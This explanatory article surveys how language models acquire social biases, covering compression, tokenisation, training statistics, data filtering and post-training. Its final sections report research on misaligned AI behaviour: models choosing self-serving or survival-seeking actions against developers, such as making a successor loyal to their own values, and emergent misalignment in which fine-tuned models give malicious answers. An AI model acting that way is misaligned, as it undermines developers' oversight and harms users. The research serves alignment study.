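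Another apparently strong effect of design may be partly an artefact. With the simplest method of handling unseen word sequences, n-gram models scored 0.51 using two-word sequences and 0.26 using six-word sequences. Kabir and colleagues interpret the low score as a bias against stereotypes or as instability. However, their scoring rule counts a tie as a preference for the non-stereotyped sentence. The exact sequences in a test sentence rarely appear in a six-word model's training data, and with this method the model gives every word the same probability after an unfamiliar sequence. Many pairs could therefore end in ties or near-ties that have nothing to do with social groups. A more sophisticated method, which falls back on shorter sequences, kept the score at 0.49, as this explanation would predict.

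Kabir and colleagues conclude that training data play the dominant role. That is true for the range they tested. Using the 2020 Wikipedia instead of the 2018 one moved the average for standard transformers from 0.34 to 0.47, while adding layers had no consistent effect. But even their GPT-2 networks had at most 14 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. A wider range of architectures or a narrower range of texts could also have changed the balance.

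### Compression and tokenisation

Quantisation, one of the most common ways to compress a finished model, stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4, for example, reduces the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16. This can alter a model's biases without retraining on new text, though it is not strictly a change of architecture, because the layers and connections stay the same.

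Compressing a model can raise or lower its measured bias, depending on the test. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, one method of 3-bit compression reduced a Llama model's preference for stereotyped sentences from 73.4% to 66.7%, where 50% is neutral. But its bias score rose from 3.8 to 13.0 on questions whose text gave no basis for an answer. Its score on a general-knowledge test also fell from 63.1% to 42.6%, so it may have looked less stereotyped on the first test only because it had become less certain in general. A larger Qwen model lost only five points on the knowledge test after the same compression, and its bias score on the ambiguous questions stayed at 2.2.

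Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 compressed versions on 13 sets of questions. In one set of conversations, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score showed no significant change. The researchers always took the most probable answer or next word, so the switches did not come from random sampling.

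Across the tests, compression was 3 to 11 times more likely to change responses a model was very uncertain about than confident ones. It seems to shift probabilities slightly, which can reverse a choice between 51% and 49% but has little effect on one between 95% and 5%. Four-bit versions changed their behaviour four to six times as often as 8-bit ones. Bias rose by as much as 18.6% for some groups and fell by as much as 14.1% for others, which a developer who checked only the total score could easily miss. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

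*Fair-GPTQ* (2025) describes a compression method that penalizes unequal treatment of groups when selecting the compressed weights. The method balanced fairness and performance better than ordinary compression.

Evidence conflicts on whether distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger one, increases or reduces bias. The 2021 survey reported stronger bias in distilled models than in the originals. Later studies described in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* found that distillation lowered toxicity in one case and social bias in another, but also reduced performance in the second case. Distillation changes both the size of the network and the material it learns from, so these results don't isolate the effect of architecture. A student can also acquire its teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning.

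Tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens, can distort the measurement of bias. Developers usually build the list of tokens by counting frequent strings in a sample of text, so a common name may be a single token while a rarer one takes several. Suppose a model gives a one-token name a probability of 0.01, and gives each token of a two-token name a probability of 0.1. The product for the second name is also 0.01, so the names tie under a rule that compares total probabilities, like the one Kabir and colleagues used. For questions with fixed answers, Hua and colleagues used the geometric mean per token, which scores the second name ten times higher. Any effect of tokenisation on the stereotypes themselves is harder to isolate, because a name that takes several tokens is usually also rarer in the training text.

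## How does human text teach a model biases, and is this unavoidable?

A model learns biases from human text because it is trained to predict that text, and the text links some groups with particular jobs, traits and crimes more often than others. A model trained on a huge, largely unselected sample of human writing will almost certainly learn these associations. Researchers disagree about whether that makes harmful behaviour unavoidable.

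### From word counts to preferences

Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", of which 70 continue with "she" and 30 with "he". Whenever training reaches a sentence with "she", it raises the model's score for "she" in that position, and a sentence with "he" lowers it. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives "she". The upward adjustment is proportional to 1 − p and the downward one to p, so they cancel out when

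0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.3 × p,

which gives p = 0.7. The average loss (using natural logarithms) is then 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each pronoun 50% and 0.76 for one that gives "she" 90%. Training therefore moves the model away from neutrality until its preference matches the proportions in the text.

Most sentence openings are too rare for a model to learn each one separately, so it has to build its predictions from associations between words. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for the associations that form in the first steps of training. An untrained model gives all V words in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, 1/V. The first correction to the link from word i to word j is therefore proportional to

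P(i) × [P(j | i) − 1/V],

where P(i) is how often word i occurs and P(j | i) is how often j comes straight after it. In a collection of children's stories, this linked "red" with "ball" and "truck". Broader links take more steps to form. The model comes to associate a word with others that occur earlier in the same passage, such as "fish" with "pond". It also comes to treat words as similar if the same words tend to precede them, as with "happy" and "sad".

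When Im and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on these stories, its weights closely matched the formulas. The similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data, where 1 is a perfect match. Pythia-1.4B, a more realistic model trained on a wide range of text, also matched the formulas well early in training, but the match weakened as it learned more than simple associations. The formulas contain only word statistics, so a model learns to link "nurse" with "she" the same way it links "fish" with "pond".

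A model can link words that never appear together. Philip Resnik's *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae. Few texts mention both, but each often appears near the word "outnumbered", which is enough to connect them. Similarly, a model could associate a hobby with women because it often appears near women's names, even if it never appears near the word "she".

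Researchers often measure the strength of such a link in a corpus with pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))].

In a corpus divided into a million short windows of text, "nurse" might occur in 1,000 windows, "she" in 50,000 and both words in 200. If the words were unrelated, we would expect them to share 1,000 × 50,000 / 1,000,000 = 50 windows. They share four times as many, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(200/50) = 2. A PMI of 0 would mean that they occur together as often as chance predicts. If "he" occurs in 80,000 windows and shares 40 with "nurse", against 80 expected, its PMI with "nurse" is −1. PMI ignores what the text means, so a sentence that criticises the assumption that every nurse is a "she" raises the score as much as a sentence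 that makes the assumption.

The associations a model learns depend on who wrote the text. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, point out that English strongly associates "doctor" with men, while many Slavic and Baltic languages associate it with men less strongly, or even with women. In 2021, women made up over 70% of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia but only 36% in the United States. *StereoTales* (2026) found that when models wrote free text in several languages, the language of the prompt could affect which stereotypes appeared, even within a single model. A model can learn political views from its corpus in the same way.

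### How output can exaggerate the text

A model that has learned the 70% figure perfectly can still write "she" for every nurse. Sampling words in proportion to the model's probabilities would make about 70% of its nurses women, but always picking the most probable word makes all of them women, much as PULSE turned most cats into dogs.

Many products use a setting between these two, called a temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the share of "she" becomes

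0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58,

or 84%. Changing the temperature back to 1 removes this exaggeration without any retraining, but it leaves the original 70%.

### When stereotypes appear during training

Yahia and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on when models learn stereotypes. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families, on two sets of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106). They counted how often each checkpoint assigned the higher probability to the stereotyped sentence.

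In the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, the scores rose most sharply in the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. In extra checkpoints from a run with the same starting weights, the CrowS-Pairs score was 0.46 before training, 0.52 after 4,000 steps and 0.58 after 20,000 steps, or about 1% of the full run. Scores then changed little through the rest of pretraining and the later stages. The model's ability to predict the last word of a passage improved over the same period.

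A score of 0.5 is not a perfectly neutral baseline. On the pairs about religion, the untrained model scored 0.21, although its random weights contain no views about religion. An untrained model gives every token a similar probability, so its score probably depends on how many tokens each sentence has relative to its length. Changes in the score during training are therefore more informative than the score at any one point.

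To find out whether the preferences came from word associations, Yahia and colleagues measured PMI in samples of the models' own training text, counting pairs of words that appeared within 40 words of each other. For the sentence about lazy or diligent Italians, for example, they calculated PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent). The larger this difference, the more a trained model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence, even after the researchers adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training and statistically significant from step 2,000 onwards in both OLMo 2 and Pythia.

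This fits the co-occurrence explanation well, but the researchers did not change the associations in the text and retrain the models. Kabir and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a causal effect. In their experiment, adding 1,000 stereotyped sentences raised the scores of some small transformers, though the effect did not hold for their larger networks.

Direct co-occurrence also leaves some bias unexplained. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) tested 28 models on sentences whose words had minimal associations with either gender in pretraining data. The models treated the genders fairly in only 9% to 41% of these sentences. Indirect links may be one reason, and a general bias towards men may be another. In Limisiewicz and colleagues' analysis of Llama 2, "he" was 9 percentage points more probable than "she" even after they accounted for the gender associations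 of the word before the pronoun.

#### Seeds and data recipes

Yahia and colleagues next compared ten Pythia models with 410 million weights that differed only in their random seed. The overall scores were similar, ranging from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied much more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. But this category has only 72 pairs, so the 19-point range is a difference of 14 pairs. Ten rounds of 72 coin tosses would typically produce a range of about 18 points, so the variation may have little to do with physical appearance. Developers also couldn't remove bias by choosing a lucky seed, because the seed that came closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the one that came closest on StereoSet.

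The researchers also compared 25 models with 1 billion weights each that differed in their pretraining data. Scores varied somewhat more across these models than across seeds, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. The effect of quality filtering also varied by corpus.

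Mixing two corpora, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, did not always produce a score between those of the two originals.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline in the mix | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

Yahia and colleagues emphasise the uneven StereoSet results, in which the 75% mixture scored higher than either corpus alone. But on CrowS-Pairs, the score rose steadily with the share of DCLM-Baseline. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points and comes from a single training run, so the StereoSet peak could be due to chance.

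#### What post-training changed

Post-training changed these preferences only slightly. The average preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The preference for racial stereotypes shrank a little in all three.

The researchers also looked for the source of the preferences inside the networks. They added noise to the model's representation of the word that named the group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original values at one position and layer at a time to see where the preference returned. It returned at almost the same positions and layers before and after post-training. Values copied from the base model into the chat model restored the preference about as well as the chat model's own values, and copying from the chat model into the base model worked similarly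 well. Post-training seems to have left the underlying associations largely in place.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their results don't quite establish this because they didn't test any debiasing method. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion weights, and only 1 to 1.5 billion in the internal experiments. Most importantly, post-training could considerably improve a chatbot's answers without changing its scores on ready-made sentence pairs.

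### Resnik's argument that harmful bias is inevitable

Many people have observed that biased data produce biased models. Resnik argues further that harmful bias follows from the basic design of language models, so it cannot be removed without changing that design.

He starts by defining bias, which many researchers do not do. Of 155 papers reviewed in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), 61 gave examples of biased behaviour instead of a definition. Resnik defines bias as the degree to which a system's output depends on its prior tendencies and not on the case in front of it. If P(o) is the probability of an output before the system considers the input, and P(o | a) is the probability once it has received input a, then

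bias = 1 / D[P(o | a) ‖ P(o)],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Take a program that recommends half of all job applicants. If a particular application moves the probability of a recommendation from 50% to 90%, the divergence is 0.53 bits and the bias is 1.9. If the same application moves it only to 55%, the divergence is 0.007 bits and the bias is 138. A program that ignores applications altogether has infinite bias.

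Bias in this sense can be harmless or even useful. Resnik considers it harmful when the system uses information it ought not to, such as an applicant's race. He proposes measuring this by comparing the system's output with what it would produce without that information, again taking the inverse of the divergence. But if removing race makes no difference to the output, the divergence is zero and the formula makes the harmful bias infinite, when it should be zero. Using the divergence itself would fix this, and Resnik's main argument does not depend on the formula.

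That argument turns on three kinds of statement about nurses, all of which he takes to be true in the United States today.

| Statement | Why it is true | Is it acceptable to rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses work in healthcare | It is part of what "nurse" means | Yes |
| Nurses often wear blue at work | Current custom | Yes |
| Nurses often wear dresses to formal events | Most nurses are women at present | Often not |

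Resnik argues that a language model has no basis for separating patterns that come from what words mean from patterns that come from how society is organised. "Nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of its meaning, and often near "she" because of social patterns. Most people would consider it inappropriate to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely than a man in a suit to be a nurse, even if the assumption is statistically right. But the training objective rewards the model for learning both associations and doesn't mark either as objectionable. Better models will not solve the problem, because a model that predicts human text more accurately will also capture more of the prejudice behind it.

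#### Why he doubts that feedback can repair it

Resnik gives several reasons why reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot remove these biases. A fairly small group of people judges the answers, following the developer's instructions, so their biases partly replace those of the many people who wrote the training text. Social norms also change, and hardly anyone today would think to test for the stigma against wearing glasses that existed during the Great Depression. Changes made for one purpose can also affect a model's other behaviour unpredictably. He cites an experiment in which a model trained to write malicious code suggested that a user unhappy with her husband hire a hitman.

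His most technical reason is that developers don't train on human preferences alone. They usually also penalise the new model for moving too far from the old one, because otherwise it may learn to produce gibberish that happens to earn a high reward. Training then maximises

average reward − β × D(new model ‖ old model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Resnik concludes that developers must trade the removal of harmful patterns against the loss of useful ones.

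The penalty makes bias harder to correct, but not impossible. The formula is at its maximum when the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). If the old model chose "she" 70% of the time and "he" 30%, giving "he" a reward 0.85β higher would bring both to 50%. The harder problem is that developers would have to anticipate every situation in which a stereotype might matter. Resnik's argument is stronger on this point. He compares the process to squeezing a balloon, where pressure in one place makes it bulge in another.

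### Associations that remain in chat models

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports the kind of hidden bias that Resnik's argument predicts. The researchers gave 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Twitter posts in African American English or standard American English. Some were matched pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the writer, using prompts that never mentioned race.

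The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other older models linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the most common stereotypes of African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly, these models gave much more positive descriptions, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive ones.

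Dialect also affected the models' decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. In further tests, neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against unusual spelling adequately explained the results.

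A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggests that human feedback made descriptions of African Americans more favourable only when the question named them. In that case, the average favourability of the top adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt used African American English instead, the average was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, which was not a significant difference. OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback between the two models, so feedback may not be the only cause of these results.

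Hofmann and colleagues offer a less pessimistic explanation than Resnik's. Developers know about open racism, so they filter it from the data and train against it, but the common feedback datasets contained no examples that taught equal treatment of dialects. The result shows that training against one form of prejudice did not remove another, but it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained against both.

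#### Word association tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a psychological test to eight chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. On an established test with questions that lacked the necessary information, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues instead gave the models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group names after each. If the names are Julia and Ben and the words concern weddings or offices, the score is

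(share of Julia's words that concern weddings) + (share of Ben's words that concern offices) − 1.

A score of 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype and 0 means no bias. In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five humanities and two sciences to "girl", and five sciences and two humanities to "boy", which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

The models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, and the larger ones tended to show more. They also made stereotyped decisions, although this bias was weaker. For instance, after writing profiles of a Black and a white candidate, GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the white one for an executive job. GPT-4 tended to make more biased decisions in prompts where it gave more stereotyped word associations. However, it did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list could have influenced the decision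 that followed.

The format explains part of the result. As in the school example from Marcuzzi and colleagues, models show more bias when they have to choose between two groups. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, its decisions were less biased, but it still said yes to women studying science less often (91% of the time) than to women studying humanities (100%).

The words "black" and "white" create another difficulty because they also name colours. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on similar tests, and found that post-training had opposite effects depending on how the questions were asked.

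| Test | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with an openly stated stereotype about "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Links "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Same association test, with wording that indicates colour | – | 93.6% |
| Same association test, with names typical of Black and white people | – | 38.5% |

In the association tests, the chat model gave almost the same results when the wording made clear that "black" and "white" meant colours, which suggests that it had been treating them as colours all along. When names were used instead, its score fell slightly on the other side of 50%, the neutral point. Bai and colleagues also found weaker bias with African names than with the word "black". Some of the most dramatic results on these tests may therefore reflect the use of "black" for gloomy or sinister things more than views about people.

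Sun and colleagues propose that the chat model avoids stereotypes only when it recognises that race is involved. To test this, they copied the internal values for "black" and "white" from a prompt that was clearly about race and inserted them while a smaller Llama 3 model took the association test. The biased share of its answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Strengthening the model's representation of race thus reduced the bias, whereas many debiasing methods are designed to weaken that representation.

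These results complicate both Resnik's account and that of Yahia and colleagues. Post-training changed the model's associations substantially, improving them on one test and worsening them on another, even though it had barely affected the smaller models' sentence-pair scores. *StereoTales* reports that harmful stereotypes remain pervasive across newer models from different developers when the models write freely.

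### Can a model tell a definition from a stereotype?

There is evidence that models represent part of the distinction that Resnik says they cannot make. Limisiewicz and colleagues compared words such as "king", whose meaning includes a gender, with jobs such as "salesperson", which are only stereotypically male or female. They had Llama models complete sentences like "The king laughed because" and fitted the results to the equation

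P(he) − P(she) = a × (stereotyped gender) + b × (factual gender) + c.

In the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, both stereotypes (a = 0.24) and factual gender (b = 0.32) influenced the pronoun. Factual gender depended mainly on a few strong dimensions in the network, while stereotypes were spread across many weak ones, so the researchers could edit the weights to target mainly the stereotypes. The edit halved the influence of stereotypes, to 0.12, and reduced that of factual gender by about a third, to 0.21. The model's general performance hardly changed.

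So the text had given the model some information about the difference. This is not surprising, since people write about male nurses but not about female kings. But the separation was far from complete, and the researchers had to supply lists of factual and stereotyped words. The experiment also doesn't address Resnik's distinction between wearing blue at work and wearing a dress to a party. Both are facts about what nurses usually do, and separating them takes a moral judgement about when to use a fact.

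Human writing contains many such moral judgements, including arguments against stereotyping nurses, and a model learns from those too. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the difference when asked, but replies that its description may be unrelated to how it makes other decisions. The dialect experiments support him. He acknowledges that he has not proved that models fail to encode the distinction, and argues that anyone who thinks they encode it should provide evidence beyond the models' own answers.

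A second reply to Resnik is that behaviour can improve even if the associations remain. A job applicant cares whether the model recommends them fairly. The fall from 49.6% to 8.1% in agreement with open stereotypes suggests that post-training helps in some such cases, although a base model may also score near 50% because it doesn't follow the instructions properly. People can likewise know a stereotype without acting on it. Resnik answers that we have long experience of human prejudice and know roughly where to expect it, whereas a model's prejudice may appear where nobody has looked.

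The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Resnik's. With current training methods, developers cannot be sure they have found every harmful association, and fixing one kind of behaviour can leave another unchanged. But the experiments do not show that any particular harmful behaviour cannot be fixed. They also provide little evidence of how much damage these biases do in practice. Resnik looked for systematic studies of real-world harm and found that nearly all the research was laboratory tests. He argues that evidence of potential harm should still be enough to justify caution, as it is with new drugs.

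He proposes building models that keep the stable meaning of a word separate from the associations it picks up in use. The stable meaning of "nurse" doesn't include gender, so a system could have a rule against using the other associations in certain decisions. He offers this as a direction for research and accepts that such models might be less useful, at least at first.

Resnik also accepts that his conclusion depends on how developers build language models today. He assumes that they train a single general-purpose model on a vast, unsystematic collection of text, with nothing besides text to connect words to the world. He writes that his conclusion that bias is inevitable could change if developers instead selected material that gave rise to less bias.

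## What happens when developers filter, reweight or add training data?

Developers can fairly reliably control what a model learns about by selecting its training data, but the effect on its behaviour is much harder to predict. A model trained without text on a specialised topic learns little about it. However, removing toxic text can make a model's toxicity harder to correct later, and training on a few thousand examples of faulty code can lead a previously polite chat model to recommend crimes. Careful selection of the kind Resnik mentioned has so far worked for some problems and not for others.

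### From web pages to a corpus

Most developers build a pretraining corpus much as Olmo 3's did, and each step involves a judgement about which text is worth learning from.

| Step | What developers do | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Source choice | Pick web crawls, books, academic papers, code | Which publications and communities to include |
| Language filter | Keep pages that a classifier recognises as, say, English | Which dialects count as English |
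| Quality filter | Apply simple rules, or score pages by their resemblance to a reference collection | Whose writing is the standard |
| Toxicity filter | Drop pages with banned words, banned web addresses or high classifier scores | What is offensive, and in which context |
| Deduplication | Delete copies and near-copies | How similar is too similar |
| Mixture weights | Repeat some kinds of text and cut others | What the model should be good at |

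Deduplication looks like the most neutral way to change training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers removed near-duplicates so that the model would memorise less of its training text. They also filtered out sexual content and sensitive personal information. Outsiders can rarely check such work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filter worked.

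The judgement is easiest to see in quality filters. OpenAI trained GPT-3's filter to favour web pages that resembled sources such as Wikipedia. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt that filter and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that the filter was more likely to rate text as high-quality if it came from a larger, wealthier or urban school. According to *Language Models* (2023), the filter's scores also did not match other ideas of quality, such as factual accuracy or a Pulitzer Prize.

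In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a widely used web corpus whose makers had deleted every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. This filter disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups, partly because it deleted pages such as articles about gay rights along with pornography.

Later audits covered more filters. *AboutMe* (2024) tested ten language and quality filters on website owners' self-descriptions and found that removal rates depended on the site's topic and the region its owner came from. *Data Caricatures* (2025) covered 16 filters, including newer ones that ask a language model to rate each text. It found that African American Language was better represented in C4's text before filtering than after.

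Small differences in removal rates add up over several steps. Suppose that 2% of web pages are in a minority dialect, and that a filter keeps 30% of other pages but only 10% of these. The dialect's share of the corpus falls to

(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.3) = 0.7%.

If the developers then use the other surviving pages twice, because they score higher, and the dialect pages once, its share falls to 0.3%.

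Quality filters are a poor substitute for toxicity filters. The audit *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that they left most toxic content in the corpus. Filter types also differed widely in how many mentions of named people, places and organisations they removed. One word list removed between 1% and 4.2% of these mentions, whereas filters based on similarity to reference documents removed between 11.2% and 44.6%.

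Developers disagree about whether quality filters are worth using. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists three large corpora built without them, including Dolma and RefinedWeb. RefinedWeb's developers used the computing time for stricter deduplication instead. Research cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that a quality classifier can raise a model's benchmark scores without improving its predictions of "high-quality" text, which suggests that some classifiers mainly select text that resembles the benchmarks.

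These audits show whose text is removed, but not how removing it changes a model. To learn that, researchers have to train the same architecture on different versions of a corpus.

### Removing a topic

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering could prevent a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and measured this knowledge with questions on related but harmless facts. To filter the data, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then deleted every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. In a less strict version, they used a classifier to identify harmless documents to keep in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there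 to 4.96%.

Always picking the longest of the four answers would get 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second, harder test in which the models scored each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, but their general knowledge did not suffer.

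The filtered models also remained largely ignorant of the material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. The suppression weakened even when the researchers fine-tuned those models on unrelated Wikipedia articles.

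But filtering only affects what is in the weights. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered ones, so a model with web search could look up the information it lacked. Adding false documents about the topic did not help either, and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology taught them to guess better. The experiment also did not include post-training.

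### Keeping toxic text so that a model can learn to avoid it

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for toxic language. They kept the amount of C4 constant, raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice with different random seeds.

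As expected, the base models generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan data increased. They also became easier to detoxify, with the best results at around 10% 4chan data. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for text the models wrote from one set of prompts. Steering means finding the direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to toxicity and shifting them the opposite way while the model writes.

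| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues propose that a network trained on few toxic examples stores toxicity mixed up with other concepts, so suppressing it also damages those concepts. In support, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal values of a model trained with 4chan data than from those of a model trained without it.

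The advantage is less clear than it looks in the table. Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than it reduced the clean model's. On a second set of prompts, when steering had reduced this ability by about the same amount in both models, their toxicity was almost equal (14.3 with 4chan data and 13.3 without). The 4chan models had also trained on more text in total. A comparison model trained with extra text from a polite forum instead would have helped separate the effect of toxic text from the effect of more, and more varied, data.

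O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked for biology but may backfire for toxicity. Precise scientific facts appear in a small fraction of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't work them out. Insulting someone requires no special knowledge, so a model can do it after training on almost any text, and it may need examples to recognise what it should avoid. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a related explanation. A model trained on no medical text can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting unfamiliar words, but toxic text consists mostly of words that also appear in ordinary text. In that paper's experiments, removing individual tokens made it easier to teach the model when to refuse, but removing whole documents made it harder.

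### Changing how the text portrays AI

Pretraining data also includes text about AI, such as science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text affects how a model itself behaves. The study compared four models, again with 6.9 billion weights and about 550 billion training tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered text. Another was trained on text without documents about AI or about sinister non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the unfiltered pretraining data. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a dilemma. One model got documents in which the AI behaved badly, and the other got documents in which it behaved well.

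The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between two actions. In one question, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the official specification or to the model's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, which served the AI's power or survival against its developers' interests.

| Pretraining text | Dilemmas covered by the synthetic documents | Other dilemmas |
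|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The improvement extended to dilemmas that the new documents did not cover, while the harm from adding bad examples did not. The benefit of good examples lasted through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action in 9% of the first group of dilemmas, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model with extra bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training, much as in Li and colleagues' result with 4chan.

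Each version came from a single training run, and questions with two answer choices are weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools and a long task. The filter also removed much more text than the other conditions added, so the missing stories about AI may not fully explain the fall from 45% to 31%. The models with good examples scored two to four points lower on average on general ability tests.

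Later training can also undo this kind of lesson with very little data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion weights on an invented job, dispatching trading ships. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens describing a charter of rules that dispatchers should follow even when it costs money. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice of ship. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which profit took priority over the charter, the figure dropped to 13%. In conversation, the model still recalled the charter and endorsed it as before.

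The two studies are compatible. The post-training that Tice and colleagues used dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, and little with dilemmas about power and deception, so it did not directly counter the habits from pretraining. Baines and colleagues did counter them directly. Pretraining text seems to set a model's default behaviour where later examples don't settle how it should act, but a few clear examples can replace that default.

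### How narrow training can spread

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model misaligned on subjects the data doesn't cover, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a small set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

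Two controls narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on the same flawed code did not have the effect either when the user had asked for it for a computer-security class. The change therefore depended on the assistant giving harmful code to someone who had not asked for it, and not on the flaws alone.

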